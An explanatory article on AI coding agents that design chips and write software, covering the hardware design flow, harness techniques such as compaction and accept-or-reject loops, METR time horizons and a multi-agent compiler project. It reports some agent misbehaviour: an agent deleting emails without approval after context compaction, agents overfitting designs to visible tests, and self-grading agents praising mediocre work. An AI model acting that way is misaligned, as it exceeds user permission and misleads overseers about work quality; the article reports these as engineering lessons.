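# AI coding agents: from writing software to designing processors

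## What a coding agent is and how a chip is designed

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running programs and acting on the results. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. Programmers use them for ordinary software, but digital chips start out as code too. Engineers describe a circuit in a text language, and a series of programs turns that text into a drawing of the shapes that a factory will form in silicon and metal. During 2026 several companies gave this work to agents and announced processors and AI accelerators that the agents had largely designed. The significance of such an announcement depends on how many of these steps the design has completed and whether anyone has made the chip.

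### The agent loop

A language model on its own gives one text response to a prompt. If that response is a program, a person has to run it and paste any errors back. A coding agent runs the program and passes the errors back to the model automatically. The programmer Simon Willison defines agents as software that will "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and regards the ability to execute code as the defining feature of coding agents.

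*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex works. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, long tasks depend heavily on how the harness manages the prompt.

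Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The last step matters most, because a model that is often wrong on its first attempt can still finish the job if something outside the model exposes the mistake. If no test covers a mistake, the agent stops with the mistake still in the code.

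### Why circuits are within reach

Most designers of digital hardware describe circuits as text in Verilog or VHDL, two hardware description languages, so an agent that can edit a Python file can edit a circuit. The checking tools also more or less suit agents, because they run from text commands. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, a chapter in YosysHQ's (2026) manual for its open-source tool Yosys, explains that any real design goes through many rounds, and each change to the source means rerunning every later automatic step with the same settings. To make these runs reproducible, toolmakers exposed their functions as text commands, and engineers keep scripts of the commands under version control next to the circuit.

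*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent, built at the startup Verkor, that produced a small processor called VerCore. According to the paper, the agent generally needs only a command shell, a file editor and a way to start subagents, which are separate model sessions that each take on part of a task.

The tools also provide more precise feedback than is available for much software work. A simulator can show that an output was 44 when it should have been 300. A timing report can show that a signal arrives 15 picoseconds late, and along which path.

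### One small circuit, from specification to factory

For example, a circuit might add two numbers and store the sum in a register, a small memory that updates once per clock tick.

**Specification.** This stage turns somebody's intention into statements that a test can check, such as two unsigned 8-bit inputs, a new sum on every tick, and a clock of 1 gigahertz. It fails if the specification is ambiguous. Eight bits can hold numbers up to 255, so 200 + 100 needs a ninth bit, and a specification that omits the output width permits two different circuits. Agents are sensitive to such gaps. Krishna and colleagues found that without an explicit limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, their agent sometimes generated a processor that was markedly slower on certain instructions. Once the specification included the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and worked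 to meet the limit.

**RTL.** From the specification, the designer or the agent writes a description of the circuit at register-transfer level, as registers and the logic between them:

```verilog
module add_reg (
  input            clk,
  input      [7:0] a,
  input      [7:0] b,
  output reg [8:0] y
);
  always @(posedge clk)
    y <= a + b;
endmodule
```

The first lines name the connections. `[7:0]` means eight wires, numbered 7 down to 0, and the output `y` has nine. The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a fixed rate. The `always` line specifies the clock's change from 0 to 1, called the rising edge, and the next line stores the sum of `a` and `b` in `y` at that moment.

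It reads like an instruction that runs once per tick, and a simulator does treat it that way. The hardware is different. As *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* explains with nearly the same two lines, the finished circuit contains an adder that computes `a + b` all the time, followed by a register that samples the adder's output on each edge. (Strictly, the primer calls this style "behavioural" and keeps "RTL" for a version with the adder on a line of its own. Everyday usage covers both.)

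A syntax error is harmless at this stage compared with legal code that describes the wrong circuit. With `[7:0]` instead of `[8:0]`, the file still compiles, but 200 + 100 comes out as 44 because the result loses its ninth bit.

**Simulation.** To catch that, the designer writes a testbench, code that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs:

```verilog
a = 200; b = 100;
@(posedge clk); #1;
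if (y !== 300)
  $display("FAIL: %0d + %0d gave %0d", a, b, y);
```

The simulator takes the RTL and the testbench and produces pass or fail messages. On request, it also writes a trace file that records every signal over time, which an engineer or an agent can use to follow a wrong value back to its origin. This adder has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a testbench can try them all. A 32-bit version has about 18 billion billion, which would take some 585 years to test at a billion per second. For all but very small circuits, engineers therefore pick their tests, compare the circuit with a reference model (a trusted program whose behavior it must match), or use formal verification, in which a computer proves that a property holds for every allowed input.

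**Synthesis.** A synthesis tool such as Yosys translates the RTL into logic gates. It takes the Verilog code and a library of the gates that the target factory offers, and produces a netlist, which lists the cells and the connections between them. For this circuit, the netlist contains nine one-bit registers and a few dozen gates. Synthesis stops with an error if the code works in simulation but has no hardware equivalent, such as a loop whose length the tool cannot determine in advance. Other problems only produce warnings. If the code sets a value in one branch of an `if` but not in the other, the tool may add an unplanned storage element to hold the old value. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* attributes this in many cases to sloppy design.

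**Place and route** is the step that positions the gates and wires them together. The tools take the netlist, a timing target and a process design kit (PDK), which contains data about one manufacturing process, such as its layers, how close two wires may lie and how fast each gate switches. OpenROAD, an open-source layout tool, first sets the chip's area and power grid, then positions the gates, builds the network that carries the clock to every register, and finally draws the wires.

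This process is quick for a very small design. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* walks through a circuit that finds greatest common divisors, which goes from Verilog to finished layout in 87 seconds. Positioning the gates and routing the wires takes 81 of those seconds. Layouts typically fail when they are packed so tightly that the router cannot fit all the wires without breaking a spacing rule. Designers usually leave room to prevent this, and the walkthrough's sample settings fill only 55% of the area with logic.

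**Timing analysis.** The tools can now add up delays, including those of the actual wires. Suppose, for illustration, that the clock runs at 1 gigahertz, which allows 1,000 picoseconds per tick. The inputs arrive 250 picoseconds into the tick, the adder takes 600, and the register needs its input stable for the last 50. That adds up to 900, leaving 100 picoseconds of slack. At 1.25 gigahertz a tick lasts only 800 picoseconds, so the slack becomes −100 and the register may store a half-finished sum. The slowest route through the logic is called the critical path. In a simple adder it follows the carry from the lowest bit to the highest, as in addition on paper.

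This step produces a report of such paths. A sample in the OpenROAD documentation, for a circuit of 368 cells, shows a worst slack of −0.015 nanoseconds, which means the circuit misses its timing target by 15 picoseconds. Sometimes a larger gate on the critical path is enough to fix that. Otherwise the designer changes the RTL, for example to use an adder that works out its carries in parallel or one that spreads the sum over two ticks, and then has to rerun simulation, synthesis and layout. Engineers call this effort timing closure. Krishna and colleagues describe late RTL changes, whether for timing or for a rare bug, as the most expensive and painful part of chip design when people make them.

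**GDSII and tape-out.** The finished layout is a GDSII file, which holds the shapes for every layer of the chip. The file first goes through sign-off, a last round of checks on timing, on the factory's spacing rules and on whether the drawn wires match the netlist. Sending it to the factory is called tape-out. The factory makes masks from the file, uses them to pattern the silicon, and returns chips. If the chips don't work, the designers have to correct the layout and have the chips manufactured again, which is called a respin.

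An engineer can run the circuit without manufacturing a new chip by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic can be reconfigured. The synthesis tool maps the design to small lookup tables instead of gates, and the engineer loads the result onto the FPGA. If the adder is wrong, the engineer can load a corrected version.

### Where hardware departs from software

All parts of a circuit operate at once. In Python, the lines `a = b` and `b = a` leave both variables with the old value of `b`. In Verilog, `a <= b; b <= a;` inside a clocked block swaps the two registers, because both read their inputs before either one updates. Because language models have seen far more software than Verilog, they can reason about Verilog as if it ran line by line, as Krishna and colleagues observed. In one case, the agent wrongly concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a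 shorter critical path, although a single line may describe a whole multiplier. The processor still worked correctly, and the agent eventually used the timing reports to correct its mistake, but this took extra time and tokens.

Physical limits also constrain chip design much more than software. A program that runs 1% slower than planned still gives correct results, but a circuit that misses its clock period by 1% may compute wrong answers at that speed. Extra area makes every chip more expensive, and the power a chip uses becomes heat. Meeting one limit can also make another harder to meet. For example, the adder with parallel carries is faster but needs more gates.

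Simulating a large chip is slow and takes a lot of server time, which limits how quickly an agent can check its work and try again. Krishna and colleagues say trace files can easily reach hundreds of gigabytes. Much of the design software is proprietary, and the project behind OpenROAD lists tool licenses among the causes of what it calls a design cost crisis. The factories' data are even harder to get. OpenROAD supports design kits from GlobalFoundries, Intel and TSMC but cannot distribute them because of nondisclosure agreements. The open kits for real factories cover old processes, at 130 and 180 nanometers. Researchers who want something modern without signing an agreement can use ASAP7, a "predictive" 7-nanometer kit that imitates an advanced process but belongs to no factory. VerCore's layout uses ASAP7, so nobody can order the chip, though anyone with the files can rebuild the layout.

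Finally, a bug in a manufactured chip often can't be patched. Firmware can work around some faults, but the wiring can't be changed, and a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants by Siemens EDA, a large vendor of chip design software, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Experienced engineers with commercial tools and months of checking still usually need another round of design and manufacturing, which is a useful baseline for judging agents.

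### Levels of evidence

*Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026), a chapter of Harvard's online textbook *Architecture 2.0*, bases the amount of evidence a design needs on how hard the next step is to undo. A choice that goes into a factory's masks needs far more evidence than a compiler setting that engineers can roll back the next day. Results from coding agents fall into five levels on this basis.

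| Level | What has happened | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | The RTL passed tests in software | Clock rate, area and power; any case outside the tests |
| Laid out | EDA tools (the software for designing and checking chips) produced a GDSII file and a timing report | Whether a factory could make it, and whether it would then behave as predicted |
| Running on an FPGA | The logic ran real programs on a reconfigurable chip | Speed, area and power as a dedicated chip |
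| Manufactured | A factory made the chip and it worked | Yield, lifetime, faults that appear only in rare conditions |
| Sold | Customers depend on it in quantity | Faults that show up only after long use |

The middle levels of the table aren't strictly ordered, because they provide evidence about different things. An FPGA runs far more clock cycles than a simulator in the same time, so it is better at exposing rare logic errors, but a design can run on one without having been laid out. A layout is better evidence about speed and size, but adds little about whether the logic is right. VerCore is at the second level, with a complete layout and a predicted clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz, but the manufacturing process it was laid out for doesn't exist.

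Announcements do not always make the level clear. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Frostbite processor has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core that executes instructions in order. The figure falls to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. Both figures come from "pre-silicon" tests, which could mean any of the first three levels, so they are predictions rather than measurements of a physical chip.

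The startup Architect Labs calls its AI accelerator, Redwood, "production-worthy" in its release. Peddie (2026) is more cautious in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, reporting that a small version runs AI models on an AMD FPGA but that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". The FPGA run is good evidence that the logic works, but it doesn't show how fast or efficient a dedicated Redwood chip would be.

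Some manufactured silicon also contains an agent's work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimized circuits used in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. Engineers developed Jalapeño with the models' help, so the fourth level applies here only to particular blocks inside the chip. Jalapeño is not evidence that an agent can take a whole chip through manufacture.

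## How an agent keeps a long task on course

An agent can fix a small bug in a few minutes, but Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, worked on the processor VerCore for 12 hours. According to Krishna and colleagues, an agent for chip design has to keep making progress over tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can take in 1 million tokens at once. The model can therefore read only a small part of the work at once, and the harness largely determines which part.

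### Why long tasks go wrong

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and files and error messages gradually fill it. Models also reason less well on long inputs, even before they reach the limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect, known as context rot. Eventually the harness has to remove some text, which may include the user's original requirements because they are among the oldest text in the window.

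Errors also build up. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 69 steps, the chance is already just under 50%.

If a test runs after every step and catches nine in ten failures, and the agent repairs the ones it catches, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of finishing all 100 steps correctly then rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

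| Failures caught and repaired | Remaining failures per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches 90% of failures thus lets the agent take on a task ten times as long at the same odds.

Real agents don't have a fixed failure rate, so these figures are only illustrations. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for a model that never corrects itself, then test how real models behave. They gave each model a table of words and numbers and asked it to keep a running sum as they named words from the table. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best small model in the main test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When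 the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that for agents on longer tasks, the risk of failure probably falls as the work proceeds. Ord's earlier model assumed a constant rate.

The assumption that failures are independent matters more for designing a harness. If failures are independent, asking the model again is a good check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples answers to each step until one answer leads by a set number of votes. In theory, this makes a million-step task feasible even if the model gets nearly one step in ten wrong. But *LEAD* (2026) points out that voting fails if the model is consistently wrong on even one step. A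 circuit simulator is more useful in that case because its output doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It still needs a good test, because an agent that misreads the specification can write the same mistake into both the circuit and the testbench.

### Summaries lose instructions

When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses ask the model to summarize the work so far and then replace the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. In *RECAP* (2026), for example, the harness prompts the model to write a handoff note for "another agent that will resume the original task", with progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. It then combines the note with the original task and the most recent step. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of agents' source code, found one cruder harness that crashes when the window overflows and another that cuts out the middle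 of the history. Of the agents compared, only Gemini CLI checked its summaries.

Agents usually keep the full history on disk, but rereading it for every summary would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and $13 to turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary. Agents therefore build each new summary on the previous one, so an instruction left out of one summary rarely reappears in later ones.

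*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The losses varied widely by model. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

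For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, compacting earlier or later made little difference to test scores, probably because the agents could reread their code from disk. But in 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions to leave something out or alone, compared with only 6% of the features that users had requested. Chip specifications contain such exclusions too. For example, VerCore's specification ruled out support for compressed instructions, a shorter encoding of common commands. If a summary omits a line like that, the agent can add the unwanted feature and still pass all its tests.

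A simple way to keep instructions from being lost in compaction is to store them separately. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In a broader test with several, mostly small, models, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. When a separate extractor collected the constraints and appended them to each summary, over 90% survived.

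Another option is to start a fresh session with a handoff file. Anthropic needed these resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it judged to be its context limit. Compaction alone didn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic removed the resets from its harness.

### Files, subagents and working copies

A long project's state is safest outside the conversation. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, describes a harness in which the first agent turns a short request into a feature list, a progress file, a startup script and a repository in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. A new session can read these files and continue, even if it has no record of the earlier conversation. A database can likewise preserve results that the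 agent needs to search or rank, such as the speeds of a hundred earlier designs.

Another way to save space is to use subagents. A subagent might read 50 files to find the cause of a bug, but only its short answer enters the main agent's context. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that the main context therefore grows more slowly. However, the main agent has to rely on a report it can't fully check without repeating the work.

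Subagents can also review work they didn't produce. Before writing the code for its multiplier, Design Conductor had a subagent trace the planned design cycle by cycle through seven situations, such as a multiplication next to a branch. Anthropic found that agents asked to grade their own work praised it even when it was mediocre, and that it was easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical. In one comparison, a single agent built a video game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. A team with a planner, a builder and an evaluator produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. That comparison changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator. With the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the evaluator worthwhile only for work at the limit of the model's ability.

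Agents that work in parallel also need separate copies of the code, or they will overwrite each other's changes. Git can create these as worktrees, which are folders that hold different versions of one project. If an experiment fails, the harness can delete its folder without touching the main design.

### Keeping only the changes that pass

An automatic check can decide whether the harness keeps a change. HORIZON, a system from NVIDIA, applies this to circuit design. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, give the rule as a pair of equations, which amount to this loop:

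```text
best = starting design
while budget remains and goal is not met:
    copy = separate working copy of best
    agent edits copy, with past results as a guide
    evidence = run_checks(copy)
    if acceptable(evidence):
        best = commit(copy, evidence)
    else:
        log_rejection(copy, evidence)
```

For a circuit, `run_checks` might compile the RTL and simulate it. The acceptance rule could require only that every test pass, or also that the new version be faster than the old one. A rejected change doesn't affect `best`, so the agent can try something risky without losing a working design. Without the log, a fresh session may repeat a failed idea.

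HORIZON stores each accepted version as a Git commit with the evidence attached, so engineers can trace how a design developed. It also reuses one model session across attempts. In its tests, about 91% of the tokens were input that the model provider had already processed and could charge less for, which makes dozens of attempts more affordable.

### Inside Design Conductor and CHIA

Design Conductor combines most of these methods in one cloud service. Worker servers run the model sessions and synchronize them through a central database. The sessions connect to tool servers, which run commands inside virtual machines or containers (isolated software environments). The main tools are the shell (Bash), editor (Edit) and subagent (Subagent) tools mentioned earlier. A separate module monitors how full each session's context window is.

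A module called DC Core sits above the sessions and manages the subagents and any larger search, such as an evolutionary algorithm that develops new designs from the best earlier ones. A persistent memory holds the agent's notes and a knowledge base on chip design. The agent uses this memory to understand unfamiliar code and keep track of the user's requirements. Each customer has a separate instance, so no code or memories pass between customers.

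Krishna and colleagues publish this outline but keep the design of the modules proprietary. Outsiders don't know what the memory stores, how the system shortens a session's context, or how DC Core decides to abandon an approach. These details could matter a great deal. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write that long-running systems tend to share the same basic parts and that one excels because of its particular mechanisms. For the second version, they rebuilt how the system handles context, subagents, memory and knowledge, and switched to newer models. The new version handled far larger tasks, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the harness.

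*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework of the same name, from the University of California, Berkeley, for building many different design loops. A researcher writes the loop as a Python program in which each node performs one task, such as querying a model, simulating a circuit or running synthesis. The program can fix the order of the nodes or let the model choose some of them through tool calls. CHIA takes more setup than Design Conductor, which largely controls its own process, but it lets the researcher guarantee that a test will run, whatever the model decides.

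CHIA can also keep the checks out of the model's reach. In a loop that adds instructions to a processor, the model writes the RTL and receives traces of failed tests, but cannot access the test system. Containers separate the model from reference designs it might copy and from confidential factory data. The Berkeley team designed this isolation for models that make mistakes, not for malicious ones.

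Long runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A typing error in one CHIA experiment disabled part of a search algorithm, and the first error messages appeared only after four hours. CHIA can save the output of each node, so researchers can correct such a mistake and resume from the point of failure. If a machine crashes, CHIA moves its tasks to another suitable machine.

### Where harnesses break

An accept-or-reject loop is only as reliable as its check. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent with access to detailed test results may fit its circuit to those tests instead of the specification. They recommend a final round with hidden random tests or an independent reference model.

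A CHIA experiment shows why hidden tests help. The agent had to adjust gem5, a software model of processors, until its cycle counts matched those of a real RTL design. After 202 rounds over ten and a half days, the average error was within 3% on the 36 programs the agent could see and just under 7% on a hidden set. In one late round, the agent added a setting tuned to the inner loop of a single visible program, and accuracy fell sharply on one of the hidden programs.

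Better feedback also helped. Partway through, the researchers let the agent test its changes on the visible programs before submitting them, and after that, many more rounds led to an improvement. Rounds with this tool cost about $20 on average, compared with $6 without it. For chips, waiting time may be a bigger obstacle than price. Yu and colleagues expect that checks which include layout or large test suites can take days or weeks, too long for an agent that learns mainly by trial and error.

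Agents also waste effort on the wrong repairs. When VerCore missed its timing target, Design Conductor tried to add pipeline stages, a major change to the processor, before looking for simpler explanations. Design Conductor's second version still sometimes proposed complex RTL changes when a small edit to a layout script would have been enough. An accept-or-reject loop can discard such changes, but only after the agent has spent effort on them.

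An agent can also check its work too much. When a user asked how many floating-point units a design contained, the second version sometimes reviewed the whole codebase and rechecked its work many times, so the user waited 20 minutes for an answer the system already had. Krishna and colleagues don't know whether the models or the harness caused this. A harness could set a smaller budget for simple questions, but it would first have to identify them.

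People still have to review the results, and Krishna and colleagues call this the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for the human designers to think through the limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts.

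## From application code to compilers and GPU kernels

Coding models started with much smaller tasks than designing a processor. In 2021 OpenAI tested its first Codex model on 164 short Python problems. That model shares little with today's Codex agent except the name. For each problem, the model received a function's name and a comment describing what the function should do, and wrote the body. OpenAI then ran a few tests to check whether the answer was right. The model solved 29% of the problems on the first try.

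In late 2023, researchers at Princeton and Chicago released SWE-bench, built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model was given a request and the whole codebase. Its patch counted as correct if it fixed the same failing tests as the programmers' own patch without breaking any others. At first, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks. Much of the added difficulty came from having to find the code that needed to change.

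An agent that builds a whole system from scratch has to decide how the parts fit together, which somebody else has already done in an existing project. A bad decision early on makes the rest of the project harder.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the size of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

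To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to a review at emptysqua.re, they earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times, people check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

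```text
P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b × (log2 h - log2 t)))
```

Here `t` is the human time, `h` is the model's horizon, and `b` sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When `t` equals `h`, the probability is one half. For example, if `b` = 0.7 and the horizon is eight hours, the model has an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

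The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and solved the rest inconsistently.

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
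| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about half that, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had too few long tasks to narrow the interval. METR (2026) listed 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for only five of them. In May, it marked every result above 16 hours as unreliable.

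The November 2026 update added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025 implies growth of a little over threefold a year.

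The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

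Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to what METR assumed, so it is hard to attribute the rapid growth since 2025 to this effect.

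None of these figures are about chips. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields.

### A compiler from sixteen agents

A compiler would take one person much longer than a day to write, and it is closer to the hardware than most software because it translates source code into the instructions of a particular processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described using 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one in Rust. The goal was to compile the Linux operating system for the x86, ARM and open RISC-V instruction sets.

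The harness was a simple script that started a Claude session in a fresh container, waited for it to finish and started another, indefinitely. There was no lead agent, and the agents could not message each other. Each one picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same problem, Git forced the second to choose another. Carlini gave some agents ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design.

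Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000. The final code was 100,000 lines long, so the agents wrote 1,400 tokens for each line of it. A line of Rust contains perhaps ten tokens, so nearly all of the output was reasoning, commands, and code that the agents later replaced.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler and worked mostly on the tests and other feedback the agents received. Test runs printed only a few lines to save room in the context window. A fast option ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours testing. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes.

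Parallel work went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to share out. It broke down at Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, the long-established free compiler:

1. The harness compiled a random majority of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
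2. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the harness moved some of those files over to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the bug.

Each agent could now work on a different bug in different files. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files, and finding those pairs took a further search. The method requires a trusted program that does the same job, like the reference model for a circuit. Without GCC to compare against, the project would have stayed stuck for longer.

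The finished compiler builds a version of Linux that boots on all three instruction sets. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own torture tests. Its defects are just as specific:

- On x86, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit startup code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to more than 60, so the compiler hands this part to GCC.
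- Its assembler and linker, the programs that turn compiler output into a runnable file, were still buggy. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
- With every optimization on, its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimization off.
- It fails on some projects, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new changes kept breaking things that had worked. That looks like a limit of Opus 4.6 on a codebase this size, and stronger models have come out since. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", as quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. That is high praise for two weeks' work, but compilers are among the best-documented programs. The agents had no internet access, but the model's training data surely included a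 great deal about how to write one.

### A browser and a deep-learning library

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used AI agents to try to build a web browser in January 2026. In its first harness, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file with locks, much as in Carlini's. Agents held their locks too long, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. When Cursor loosened the locking, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. Giving the agents different roles worked. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each finished one task without considering the rest of the project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

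Hundreds of agents using GPT-5.2 ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Programmers who then downloaded the code found that it didn't compile and that it relied on existing libraries to parse web pages. Cursor repaired the build within days, and the browser then displayed real pages with obvious glitches. A line count published before anyone outside has built the program is very weak evidence, and here a single command would have shown the problem.

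*VibeTensor* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes how agents built lower-level software, a library for training neural networks in the style of the popular PyTorch that also manages its own GPU memory. People set the goals, and agents wrote every change and ran the tests. Nobody reviewed the individual edits. The library trained three kinds of small model correctly, but more slowly than PyTorch. NVIDIA's team calls one cause the "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are sensible by themselves combine badly. For instance, a lock that kept one stage of training safe could leave fast GPU code waiting, even when every part passed its own tests.

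### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs thousands of times in parallel, each time on a different piece of the data. (It has nothing to do with the Linux kernel.) The following one, in NVIDIA's CUDA language, adds two lists of numbers and replaces any negative result with zero, a common step in neural networks:

```cuda
__global__ void add_relu(const float* a, const float* b,
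                         float* y, int n) {
  int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
  if (i < n)
    y[i] = fmaxf(a[i] + b[i], 0.0f);
}
```

Each copy of the function, or thread, works out its own position `i` and handles one element. The arithmetic is trivial, so the GPU spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory. With separate kernels, each element takes five memory transfers: two reads and a write for the addition, then a read and a write for the zeroing. The combined kernel needs three, so it can run up to 5/3 times as fast if memory is the bottleneck. Programmers call this fusion, and it's one of the simpler optimizations. The speed of matrix multiplication kernels also depends on how much data fits in the small memories next to the arithmetic units, and on the order in which threads access it.

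GPU kernels are the software closest to circuit design. The programmer still writes code but has to think about parallel work, data movement and the physical size of memories. Unlike a circuit design, a kernel can run on an existing chip, so an agent can measure its speed within seconds instead of predicting it.

KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford released in early 2025, set the usual way of scoring. An agent gets one of 250 pieces of PyTorch code and writes a faster replacement. The harness runs both versions on random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing a small difference because adding decimal numbers in another order changes the rounding. It then times both. The score is

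```text
fast_p = (tasks with correct output and speedup above p) / (all tasks)
```

With `p` = 1, this is the share of tasks on which the agent's kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch. In 2025, the best reasoning models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks without further help.

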